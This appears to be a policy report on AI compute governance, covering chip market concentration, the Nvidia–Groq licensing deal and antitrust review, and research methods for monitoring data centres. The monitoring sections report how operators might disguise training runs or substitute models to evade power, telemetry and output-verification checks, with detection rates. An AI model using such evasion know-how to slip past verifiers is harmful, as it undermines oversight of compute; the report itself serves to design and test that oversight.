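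Two developments could slow this trend. Nvidia reported that hyperscalers accounted for slightly over half of its data center revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026, but that its other customers led the growth. Also, once Anthropic owns TPUs, not all TPUs will count as Google's. The 400,000 TPUs in SemiAnalysis's account would equal over 900,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 5% of the world total at the end of 2025.

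Ownership is still much less concentrated than design. If Google has 25% and the other four hyperscalers split 46% equally, the five together contribute about 1,150 points to the HHI. The smaller owners add little, so the total stays below the 1,800 threshold. A regulator trying to reach most of the world's AI chips through their owners would need to deal with five companies, all American.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad. This includes chips from Huawei, which overtook Nvidia that year as China's leading source of computing power after official Nvidia exports paused. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which would raise the share to about 8%. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the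 top of that range smuggled chips would account for most of China's AI computing power.

A newer Epoch AI estimate, based on customs records and domestic production, counts chips by location rather than owner. It puts 72% of the computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. An older figure of 15% for China, from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covers only the large computing clusters in that study's dataset. All these estimates put China far behind the United States, and China's largest sites are also smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

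### Use

Epoch AI also estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and inference. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX. The last column compares each median with the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, assuming a chip goes into use three months after its sale.

| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of operating total |
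|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the operating total. If installation takes six months, the operating total falls to about 12 million and their share rises to 51%. Epoch AI's judgment that they probably used less than half therefore depends partly on how quickly data centers install new chips. The remaining chips run smaller developers' models, open-weight models, and systems that recommend posts or choose advertisements.

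The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported, because the company disclosed its electrical capacity, 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI converts that figure into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales mix, and a separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives almost the same number, 1.64 million. The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in a memo to investors, about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for it. For Google and Meta, the main difficulty is separating the chips their laboratories use from those used for the parent company's other work.

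### What is known about inference alone

OpenAI used more computing power for research than for inference in 2024, but split it roughly evenly between the two in 2025. Half of OpenAI's total is about 870,000 H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world's operating capacity. The total probably leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI's high estimate is that these chips equal a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Including them at that estimate would raise inference to about 60% of all computing done with or for OpenAI's models. Anthropic used most of its 2025 computing budget for research and training.

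No public dataset cleanly separates inference chips from training chips, because most AI chips do both and operators can switch them between the two. Sales data are also least complete for the chips built mainly for inference. Epoch AI's documentation lists no estimates for Cerebras or Groq, and its ownership data omit Microsoft's and Meta's in-house chips. For the chips it counts, Epoch AI warns that H100-equivalents are most accurate for training, so a company whose chips have unusually fast or slow memory could have a much larger or smaller share of inference than of H100-equivalents.

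In June 2026, *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) reported that Nvidia's dominance was extending from training into inference. Several facts make this plausible. Nvidia has kept its share of new computing power since early 2024, while inference has grown quickly. OpenAI, which has around a billion users, runs mostly on Nvidia chips. The technology Nvidia licensed from Groq also gives it a product that answers faster than its GPUs could. But these facts do not show that Nvidia's share of inference has risen, and the companies that run the most inference have been finding alternatives.

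TPUs are the strongest of these alternatives. SemiAnalysis found that Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300. That comparison predates large sales of Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips, from which Nvidia had recognized no revenue by July 2026. SemiAnalysis also notes that Anthropic uses its TPUs mainly for training, so not all TPU growth is for inference.

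Amazon has a large fleet of Trainium chips but few outside customers for them. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had about 58% of Trainium2 capacity at the end of 2025, so the chip's success depends heavily on one company. The Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES forecast that in 2026 Google would ship 3.3 million of its own chips, Amazon 1.47 million, Meta 600,000 and Microsoft 330,000. The Google forecast averages about 830,000 chips a quarter. By Epoch AI's count, Google approached that rate only in the third quarter.

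The other challengers are smaller or further from large-scale use. AMD had 5% of new computing power in the last quarter of 2025, and Huawei had 3%. Weak demand for the MI325X and export controls had held back AMD's sales earlier that year. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to use Cerebras processors to make ChatGPT answer faster, according to New Market Pitch's *What is the latest update in the AI chip market?*. Microsoft announced its Maia 200 inference chip the same month. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which counts the chips named in research papers, concludes that Nvidia's challengers are "moving, but still not displacing it". Papers mostly reflect what researchers use, so they are weak evidence about commercial inference.

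Nvidia is probably the largest supplier of inference hardware, but it is unproven that its lead is growing. The biggest laboratories have the money and engineers to adapt their software to several kinds of chip. Smaller companies have fewer options and may remain more dependent on Nvidia, even if the laboratories move some of their business elsewhere.

### Which layers are consolidating

Consolidation is clearest in ownership and use. The table compares similar measures over time. Its figures for use are Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic divided by all the computing power sold to date, which roughly tripled in 2025. Nvidia's earlier share is given as a range because the Trainium2 count was later reduced.

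| Layer | Measure | Earlier | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia's share of new computing power | 62–64% (early 2024) | 65.5% |
| Ownership | Five hyperscalers' share of the total | 63% (early 2024) | 71% |
| Use | OpenAI's and Anthropic's share of the total | 9% (end of 2024) | 15% |

Design is highly concentrated but shows no clear trend, since the change in Nvidia's share is well within the error of the estimates. Manufacturing was already concentrated in TSMC at the start of the period. Concentration in use rose more, relative to its starting point, than concentration in design or manufacturing. That increase would disappear only if the 2024 estimates were near the top of their ranges and the 2025 estimates were near the bottom.

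OpenAI and Anthropic could come to use a much larger share. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples. After t years their share is

20% × (4/3)ᵗ

It reaches 40% in about two and a half years and 80% in less than five. Spending in 2026 fits the first part of this path. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Shortages also favor customers who can pay the most. Hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

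The path cannot continue for long unless the whole industry expands much faster. Once the two companies use most of the world's chips, their computing power can grow only about as fast as the total supply. Investment in AI chips and data centers was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth from there would require spending to more than double every year.

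## The Nvidia–Groq deal and competition law

In December 2025, Nvidia licensed the chip technology of Groq, a startup competing with it in inference, and hired Groq's leaders and many of its engineers, but did not buy the company. The Justice Department has been investigating whether Nvidia structured the deal this way to avoid antitrust review. The case matters for compute governance because it concerns how much governments learn, and how much they can do, when control over AI chip design changes hands.

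### What Nvidia paid for

Groq announced the deal on December 24. Its statement, quoted in *AI chip shake-up*, describes a non-exclusive license, which leaves Groq free to license the same technology to others. Jonathan Ross, Groq's founder and chief executive, and Sunny Madra, its president, moved to Nvidia with other staff. Kwon (2026) reports in the South Korean news article *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전…주주들 "수십억달러 손실"* that about 150 to 200 engineers moved. Simon Edwards, previously the finance chief, took over the remaining business, including GroqCloud, the service through which customers use Groq's chips remotely.

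News outlets disagreed about the price and, at first, about whether Nvidia was buying Groq. CNBC reported that Nvidia was buying the company for $20 billion, but a source told AFP that no sale had taken place, according to SpaceDaily. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) states that it did not buy any Groq shares, existing products or customer contracts. Nvidia paid $13 billion at closing and owed another $4 billion within a year, for the total of $17 billion that some later reports use. In April 2026 it still owed almost all of the $4 billion, according to a quarterly filing by Nvidia (2026).

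The missing $3 billion is probably Nvidia stock for the people who moved from Groq to Nvidia. Groq shareholders who are suing over the deal allege that about $17 billion went to Groq for the license and about $3 billion in restricted stock went to certain managers and employees. Accounting rules generally treat stock as pay if employees earn it by staying in their jobs, so it would not appear in the purchase price.

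In its accounts, Nvidia valued the technology itself at $2.5 billion, based on the cost of recreating it, and recorded $14.4 billion, or 85% of the total, as goodwill, the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets. Nvidia attributes the goodwill mainly to the workforce and the future development of the licensed technology. Under American accounting rules, a company records goodwill only when it acquires a business, so Nvidia's accountants treated the license and the hiring together as one acquisition. Merger law uses different definitions, so the accounts do not settle the legal question, but they make it hard to present the license and the hiring as unrelated decisions.

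Groq has since been raising $650 million to rebuild, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. Downing (2026) reported in *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* that by October 2026 Groq planned to install Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX racks. Groq is therefore becoming a customer for chips built on its own technology.

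### How a license can avoid merger review

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department before a large acquisition, and normally to wait 30 days before closing it. The agencies can extend the wait by demanding more documents, and they can ask a court to block the deal. When Nvidia and Groq made their agreement, the Act applied to purchases of voting shares or assets worth more than $126.4 million. The price was more than 130 times that amount, so only the form of the deal could have kept it outside the rule.

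Nvidia bought no shares, so the question is whether it acquired assets. The agencies generally treat an exclusive license as an asset purchase, because the owner gives up the right to use the technology or license it to anyone else. A non-exclusive license lets the owner keep those rights and normally requires no merger filing. Hiring people doesn't require one either, because companies don't own their employees.

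Under a federal regulation, if companies use a transaction or other device to avoid the duty to notify, the agencies disregard the device and apply the law to the substance of the deal. To use this rule against Nvidia, the government would have to prove, presumably from internal documents, that the company chose a license to avoid notification. It would also have to show that the deal was in substance an acquisition the law covers.

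A deal that needs no filing can still be illegal. The Clayton Act forbids acquisitions of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and it also forbids using improper means to gain or keep a monopoly. The government can sue under either law after a deal has closed. It would not have to show that Nvidia controls Groq, because the Clayton Act covers purchases of assets. The Next Web therefore overstates the difficulty when it argues that a case would be hard because antitrust law generally looks for a change of control and a non-exclusive license transfers none. The government would still have to persuade a court that a license and a group of new employees amount to an asset.

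A European precedent is Microsoft's 2024 deal with the AI startup Inflection, in which Microsoft took a non-exclusive license and hired most of the startup's staff. Britain's competition authority decided that the deal counted as a merger and cleared it after a review. The European Commission also considered it a merger, but dropped the matter after the member states that had asked for a review withdrew their requests. The Next Web is concerned that European rules may leave a gap for such deals. Both authorities considered the Inflection deal a merger, so any gap seems more likely to come from limited jurisdiction over small companies than from the deals' legal form.

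### The senators' letter and the Justice Department inquiry

On March 19, 2026, Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, arguing that Nvidia had "effectively acquired Groq in all but name" (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They called the method "reverse acquihiring" and noted that Nvidia had made a similar deal in September 2025 with Enfabrica, a startup that designs links between chips. They said a license to Groq's technology was worth much less to other companies now that the engineers who would improve it worked for Nvidia. They asked Huang why Nvidia had not simply bought Groq, how many Groq employees it had hired, who would own the chip designs, and whether other companies could still license them.

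The letter's most concrete evidence of harm concerns OpenAI, which had reportedly been considering Groq's chips for some inference tasks. The talks ended after the deal, and OpenAI later agreed to buy 3 gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity from Nvidia. We would expect this if Nvidia had removed a rival, but OpenAI had also turned to Cerebras in January, so it still had another source of fast inference chips. The letter's evidence for Groq's technical lead is weaker, consisting of a 2024 remark by one of Groq's investors and Groq's own claim that its chips use as little as a tenth of the energy of GPUs.

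The senators also cite Nvidia's share of about 90% of high-end data center GPUs. Groq does not make GPUs, so this figure matters only if a court puts both kinds of chip in one market. If the market were all AI chips and Nvidia had 65% of it, Groq would have needed a share of only

100 ÷ (2 × 65) ≈ 0.8%

to raise the concentration index by the 100 points at which the 2023 merger guidelines presume harm. No public estimate shows whether it had that much. With a smaller share, the case would rest on what Groq might have become, which is harder to prove.

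On September 9, 2026, the New York Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the Justice Department was investigating the deal (Reuters, *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports*, 2026). The department had opened the inquiry soon after the December announcement and sent Nvidia a formal request for information. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that Groq's story showed the American system "working as designed to promote innovation, reward entrepreneurs, and benefit consumers". The reply defends the deal's results but does not explain why Nvidia chose a license. In early October, Kwon still described the inquiry as open.

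By then the deal had also led to a private lawsuit. On October 2, two former Groq engineers who had held company stock sued in Delaware. According to Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*, they accuse Groq's directors and a former officer of handing over its technology and engineers without holding a shareholder vote or trying to get the best price. Groq calls the suit baseless and says the deal brought substantial value to the company, its investors and its employees.

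The shareholders are suing over the price and the missing vote, so a victory for them would not establish harm to competition. But Delaware law requires a shareholder vote when a company sells substantially all of its assets, and the court may have to decide whether Groq did so. The suit could also bring out documents about why the two companies chose a license, which is what the Justice Department is asking.

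### Whether fewer suppliers make oversight easier

Sastry and colleagues listed the concentrated supply chain among the features that make computing hardware governable, partly because fewer suppliers are easier to supervise. They also warned that compute governance could centralize power. A chip designer knows what its products can do, keeps records of its sales and can build in features such as a location check. A regulator that wants this information and these features from the whole industry has to deal with each designer separately. At the end of 2025, agreements with Nvidia and Google would have covered about 83% of the AI computing power sold. A large supplier can also afford more compliance staff than a startup and has more to lose if the government suspends its export licenses.

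Groq was so small that absorbing it adds very little to this coverage. Nvidia also doesn't necessarily know where its chips end up. Its direct customers include distributors and server manufacturers as well as cloud companies, and two of them accounted for 22% and 14% of its revenue in the year to January 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The deal may even have made Groq's chips harder to supervise. Groq designed the chips in GroqCloud, operated them and dealt with the customers. Nvidia sells the Groq 3 in racks for other companies to install, so this kind of chip will have more owners even though fewer companies design it.

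The opposing argument is that a dominant supplier, though easy to find, is hard to discipline. A government can halt a small company's sales without much effect on anyone else, but halting Nvidia's would stop much AI data center construction, and both the government and Nvidia know this. The senators make a related complaint that the AI industry is "held hostage" to Nvidia's product decisions. Dependence on one designer also creates a single point of failure. For example, if a buyer found a way to defeat Nvidia's location check, the method might work on most of the world's AI chips.

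Nvidia also has a financial interest in selling to customers whom the rules exclude. It took a $4.5 billion charge over the H20 license requirement, less than the $5.5 billion it had first expected. The government licensed some H20 sales in August 2025 and small quantities of the H200 in February 2026. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* reports only about $60 million in revenue under the H20 licenses. The later licenses are weak evidence that a supplier this important can get rules relaxed, because the government had its own reasons to grant them, such as the 25% tariff it collects on the H200s. More competition would not remove this motive to sell. AMD's MI325X is eligible for the same case-by-case review, and a struggling rival might need the Chinese market more than Nvidia does.

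Nvidia's investments create a conflict of interest that does depend on its size. In the year to January 2026 it put $17.5 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds, including AI developers that use its chips, and it spent another $18.6 billion on private holdings in the following three months. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) mentions criticism of such deals as circular, because Nvidia invests in companies that then buy from it. If a law required Nvidia to check its customers, it would be checking some companies that it partly owns. The senators' letter also refers to earlier antitrust investigations in the United States, the European Union and Britain. The practices at issue included bundling chips with software and giving priority access to chips to companies in which Nvidia held a stake. The letter does not report how those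 investigations ended.

Other governments can also put pressure on a dominant supplier. China's antitrust regulator has made preliminary findings against Nvidia concerning its compliance with American export controls, under which it sold weaker chips in China. Nvidia could therefore be punished in China for following American rules. As of February 2026, it faced possible fines and restrictions on its Chinese business, according to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of Nvidia's annual report.

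Whether having few suppliers helps a regulator depends on the rule. Reporting sales costs a supplier little, so the regulator benefits from dealing with only a few and rarely needs to threaten them. A rule that takes away billions of dollars in sales gives a supplier a strong reason to fight, and the supplier's importance to the economy makes the rule harder to enforce. Because new chip designers would still depend on TSMC or Samsung, governments could encourage competition in design and still have only a few manufacturers to supervise.

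The antitrust evidence does little to resolve this disagreement. A high market share or the loss of a rival can show that Nvidia is able to charge more or innovate less, but not whether dangerous users get the chips or whether the models that run on them are safe. The senators' letter does not discuss the risks of AI models. Its security argument is that weak competition at home would help China build better chips.

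The aims of competition policy and oversight can also conflict. Antitrust agencies count cheaper and faster inference as a benefit to customers, but it makes a training-compute threshold less effective because developers below the threshold can afford more inference to make up for less training. If Nvidia used market power to keep prices high, it would slow this substitution but also make inference more expensive for safety researchers.

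### What each outcome would change

If the Justice Department takes no action, other companies may copy the structure. The Next Web reports that Nvidia has already used it again, paying $6 billion to license the "model factory" of the AI developer Poolside and hiring 109 of its staff. It also reports talks between Nvidia and Rebellions, a South Korean designer of inference chips. Officials might learn of important changes in chip design from the news rather than from merger filings. The loss to AI regulators would be limited, because merger filings are confidential and go to the two antitrust agencies. An AI regulator that wanted advance notice of such deals would need its own reporting rule, which could explicitly cover licenses and group hiring.

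A fine would probably be small. The Justice Department cannot impose one under the Clayton Act's ban on harmful acquisitions, for which the usual remedy is a court order. The most likely basis is a failure to notify, which carries a penalty of up to $53,088 a day. Counted from the announcement to December 5, 2026, that comes to

346 × $53,088 ≈ $18 million

Nvidia earned $120 billion in its last financial year, a rate at which it earns the amount of the fine in about 80 minutes. The fine would leave the chips, the engineers and the license where they are. Its value would be as a precedent, giving companies planning similar deals a reason to notify the agencies first.

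Wider licensing would go further, but Groq can already license its original technology, so a useful remedy would have to include the improvements that Nvidia has made since, and perhaps help from the engineers. New designers could then sell competing SRAM chips. A regulator would have more companies to deal with but would depend less on Nvidia's cooperation. The American government would also have to control who receives the designs, because a chip that works without high-bandwidth memory is especially useful to Chinese companies that cannot buy that memory. An antitrust settlement would not normally include duties such as reporting sales or checking customers, so those would have to come from other laws.

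According to The Next Web, the Justice Department is unlikely to make Nvidia unwind the deal. Unwinding it would also be difficult. Because Nvidia bought no Groq shares, a court could not undo the deal by ordering a sale of shares. It could cancel the license and free the engineers from any promise not to return, but it could not order them back to Groq or make them forget what they know. Canceling the license would also jeopardize a product that Nvidia is already manufacturing and Groq plans to install. Even if Groq recovered its staff, it would need years and a great deal of money to become a significant supplier, and until then a regulator would face almost the same market as before.

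## Monitoring data centers that run models

A regulator has to find out what data centers do with their chips, whoever supplies them. Large training runs are the easiest work to notice. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of power problems, describes training as thousands of processors running at or near full power for days to months. The processors have to exchange results after every step, so they need fast links and usually share one network. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) notes that this makes training very hard to move, while operators can copy inference to many sites. Inference can be spread out this way because users' requests don't depend on one another. Its load also rises and falls with users' daily activity.

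Training also draws power in a regular cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that the processors calculate at high power, then draw less while they exchange corrections to the parameters, repeating this about once a second. A server that runs models adds and drops requests at every step, which blurs any such cycle. A law can also require notice before a training run begins, whereas inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model. Caputo adds that when growth came through pre-training, regulators could track companies by tracking scarce chips and energy, and expects the field to become more diffuse if other methods take over.

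### Counting chips

Monitoring starts with a list of owners and sites, compiled from sales records, building permits and satellite images. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes collecting several years of sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. It argues that even secret government projects have probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

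*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to show how many AI chips can be traced through public information. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them, but only 15% to particular buildings. The total matches Epoch AI's count in H100-equivalents, so it is probably not a number of physical chips. Epoch AI had looked only for large sites, and a government with inspectors and access to company records could find more. Epoch AI attributed 1.1 million of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner to China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

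Monitoring is weakest at small sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably reveal data centers above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. If one copy of a model needs three dozen chips, a site just below that size could run about 280 copies. This matters little for a rule on frontier training, which needs far more chips in one place, but a lot for inference, because a company could divide a service among twenty such sites without slowing any single answer. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the hardware needed for a violation decreases, finding hidden chips becomes infeasible before tracking new chips or supervising known sites does.

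### Power and network traffic

At a known site, the simplest instrument is a power meter that the operator does not control. Kimpson and colleagues designed software to detect training runs from power readings. It takes at least two readings a second, splits the record into 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then looks for a strong frequency that shifts only slowly from one piece to the next, because overheating chips and congested links change the pace of a real run. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught only 59% of simulated runs when their pace drifted slightly. The tracking method caught at least 96% of undisguised runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of inference recordings. At that rate, a site monitored around the clock would produce almost three false alarms a day, so a verifier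 would have to combine many recordings.

The researchers also tried eight ways of hiding a training run, and only one defeated the tracker. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but the tracker still detected at least 87% of such runs from a full day of recordings. In small experiments, the method also required 93% to 267% more computation to train an equally good model.

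These results come from simulated power data, not a working data center. The simulation also leaves out batteries large enough to flatten a site's load completely. Other equipment with a regular cycle can set off the alarm. If a site only runs models, the meter shows how much electricity they used. This sets an upper limit on the computation but doesn't show what the computation was for.

A verifier can make more specific checks using network traffic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a device on every data cable connecting a site to the outside world. The device computes a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and sends only the hash to the verifier, while the operator keeps the data. Later the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator must produce the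 matching data and show, in a secure facility, that declared work accounts for it. The chance of finding a false record grows with the number of checks. With 3,200 checks, a verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand, but only about a 0.0003% chance if one record in a billion is false. The method is therefore better at detecting bulk use of an undeclared model than a single dangerous answer.

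The device is still a design, though its inventors think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. It is meant to keep the results of secret work from leaving the site, but it cannot directly prevent the work. It also creates a large archive, because each token of a streamed answer carries about 200 bytes of packaging. A service giving a billion 1,000-token answers a day would have to store about 200 terabytes a day for as long as the agreement required.

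A verifier could also limit training by restricting the network between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links can carry text answers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. Under the assumptions of the report's first training example, a group of 128 H100s would need about three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP on its own. Training methods that need less communication could weaken this restriction, which by design does not limit inference.

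### Telling training from inference

The next step is to classify the work on individual chips. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. A program uses these readings to estimate the probability that the GPU is training a model. Training can be detected this way because its backward pass requires extra computation.

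The detection program had a false-positive rate of about 3%. In a data center with 100,000 GPUs running inference, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 GPUs in any half-minute. The verifier could ignore isolated alarms and look for large groups of GPUs that stay flagged, since a frontier training run needs thousands of chips working together. Disguised training was also easier to catch when it ran on several GPUs instead of one, with detection rates of at least 99.6% on several GPUs.

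The larger problem is that whoever controls a computer's software can forge the readings. A cloud company can use this method on its customers because they do not control the underlying machine, but a regulator using it on the cloud company would need tamper-resistant counters, signed transmissions and protection for the monitoring software.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) use a classifier to identify a GPU's workload from the current measured by a probe clamped around its power cables. The operator's software can change the current only by changing the work. They recorded 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and tested the classifier on models it had not encountered. The disguises they tried reduced the operator's training speed by 28% to 69%. However, they used only one GPU, an H200, and someone would have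 to install and guard probes inside the data center.

| | Kimpson and colleagues | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Power of the whole site | Current into one GPU | Nine readings from the chip |
| Readings per second | 2 or more | 10 million | 1 |
| Evidence | Simulation | 930 recordings on one H200, plus 680 with disguises | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models |
| Main result | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected | 97% accuracy | 98.2% accuracy |
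| Disguises new to the classifier | Not applicable | At least 99% detected for three of four | 95.2% accuracy on average |
| Hardest disguise | 27% of five-minute recordings, 87% of day-long runs | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule | 43–87% |

The measured results are good enough to justify trials in real data centers, but a correct label can still mislead a regulator. A laboratory could spend months generating training data for its next model, and an accurate classifier would label all of that work as inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that training and inference will become harder to tell apart as their computations become more similar.

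### Checking which model answered

A provider may declare that a site runs a particular model, which it has tested for dangerous abilities. A verifier with a trusted copy of that model can run the same prompts and compare the answers. The answers can differ even when the model is the same, because computers round numbers, and the order in which a chip adds them affects the last digits. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model produced 80 different answers when given the same prompt 1,000 times on settings meant to remove randomness.

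One verification method has the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. More than 98% of the provider's tokens then match those chosen by the verifier's copy of the model. Where they differ, the verifier calculates how far the provider's token was from the one its own copy would have chosen, and averages the result over many tokens. The method uses the prompts, answers, seeds and a trusted copy of the model to score how far the service departs from its declared settings. Because the answer already exists, the verifier can process all its tokens at once, often three to five times as fast as generating them.

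Within 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished honest providers from those that save money by shortening the model's parameters to 4 bits, with an AUC above 0.999 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Two tokens are enough if the provider also sends compressed samples of the model's internal calculations. Small changes were harder to detect when the provider and verifier used different GPUs. For one of the three models, the basic score could not reliably distinguish a setting that made the output slightly more random from the ordinary differences between A100s and H200s.

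A customer without a copy of the model can test a service from outside. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) examines relays, services that pass requests on to model providers. Its test sends 250 requests and compares the pattern of answers with what the claimed model would be expected to produce. On average, the test distinguished all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models from honest service, though a single audit can still miss one.

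Such substitutions do happen. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that did not match the published parameters. Most of this research concerns providers who cut costs, but a regulator might worry more about a provider that declares a tested model and runs a stronger one. The 240 pairs also cover this case, because they include each model as a substitute for every other. These methods can only check answers that the verifier receives, so they would miss a laboratory's internal use unless something like the hashing device forced the laboratory to hand over samples.

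Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the need for a trusted copy, because they let the provider show that a given model produced an answer without revealing the model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that this takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2. One system that Karvonen and colleagues describe takes 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, proving a 1,000-token answer would take about a month.

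Hardware attestation is much faster. The chip contains a secret key from its manufacturer and uses it to sign a statement about the software it has loaded. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The verifier learns which program and model the chip started with, but has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's design. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single method of checking chips for hidden flaws was sufficient against a very capable attacker. They designed their network device so the two sides would not have to trust the same processor.

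### Usage records

Commercial providers already count the tokens in each request because they charge by the token. Ansari found that all four providers in the study (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) keep these counts, with separate figures for reasoning or for text that the system can reuse. The providers also link requests to customer accounts, which matters for know-your-customer rules. A regulator could use these records to work out a model's total use by customer and by day.

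However, the provider writes the records itself, and a laboratory's own agents may not go through the billing system. Location records usually show which region handled a request, not which machine ran it. Providers also delete the contents of requests. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets some customers opt out of storage.

A regulator could compare the records with the physical capacity of the site. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose using sensors such as power meters to estimate how much work the chips did, then checking whether the declared work adds up to that amount. Take a site with 10,000 H100s, and suppose the regulator expects them to work at 40% of their rated speed. In a day they would perform

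10,000 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP

If the operator declares 500 billion tokens from a model with 500 billion parameters, that accounts for 5 × 10²³ FLOP, 27% less than expected. The operator may be hiding the rest, or the chips may have run at 29% of their rated speed and done no undeclared work. Utilization that low is plausible because memory often limits inference. Baker and colleagues list estimating achievable utilization among the unsolved research problems.

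They propose six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, programs for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each is meant to provide evidence independently of the others. The three that rely on people could start with little preparation. They think the three technical ones will probably remain possible to circumvent until research makes substantial progress. Their proposals cover only the use of thousands of chips for several months, which includes a large commercial service but not one person's long-running agent.

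### Commercial tools and regulatory assurance

Ansari sorts the tools for overseeing inference into twenty mechanisms: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. Each has one of four readiness ratings:

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider uses the underlying technology commercially | 15 |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or expansion | 2 |
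| Requires R&D | Important parts are missing and may take five to ten years | 2 |
| Speculative | No working implementation exists | 1 |

The fifteen mechanisms include token counts, customer accounts, output filters, rate limits and ways to suspend a customer. Attestation of inference and a log of which parts of a model handle each request are near-term. Zero-knowledge proofs and a signed certificate for each answer need research. The speculative mechanism is measuring the power used by individual requests, which requires much finer measurement than metering a whole site.

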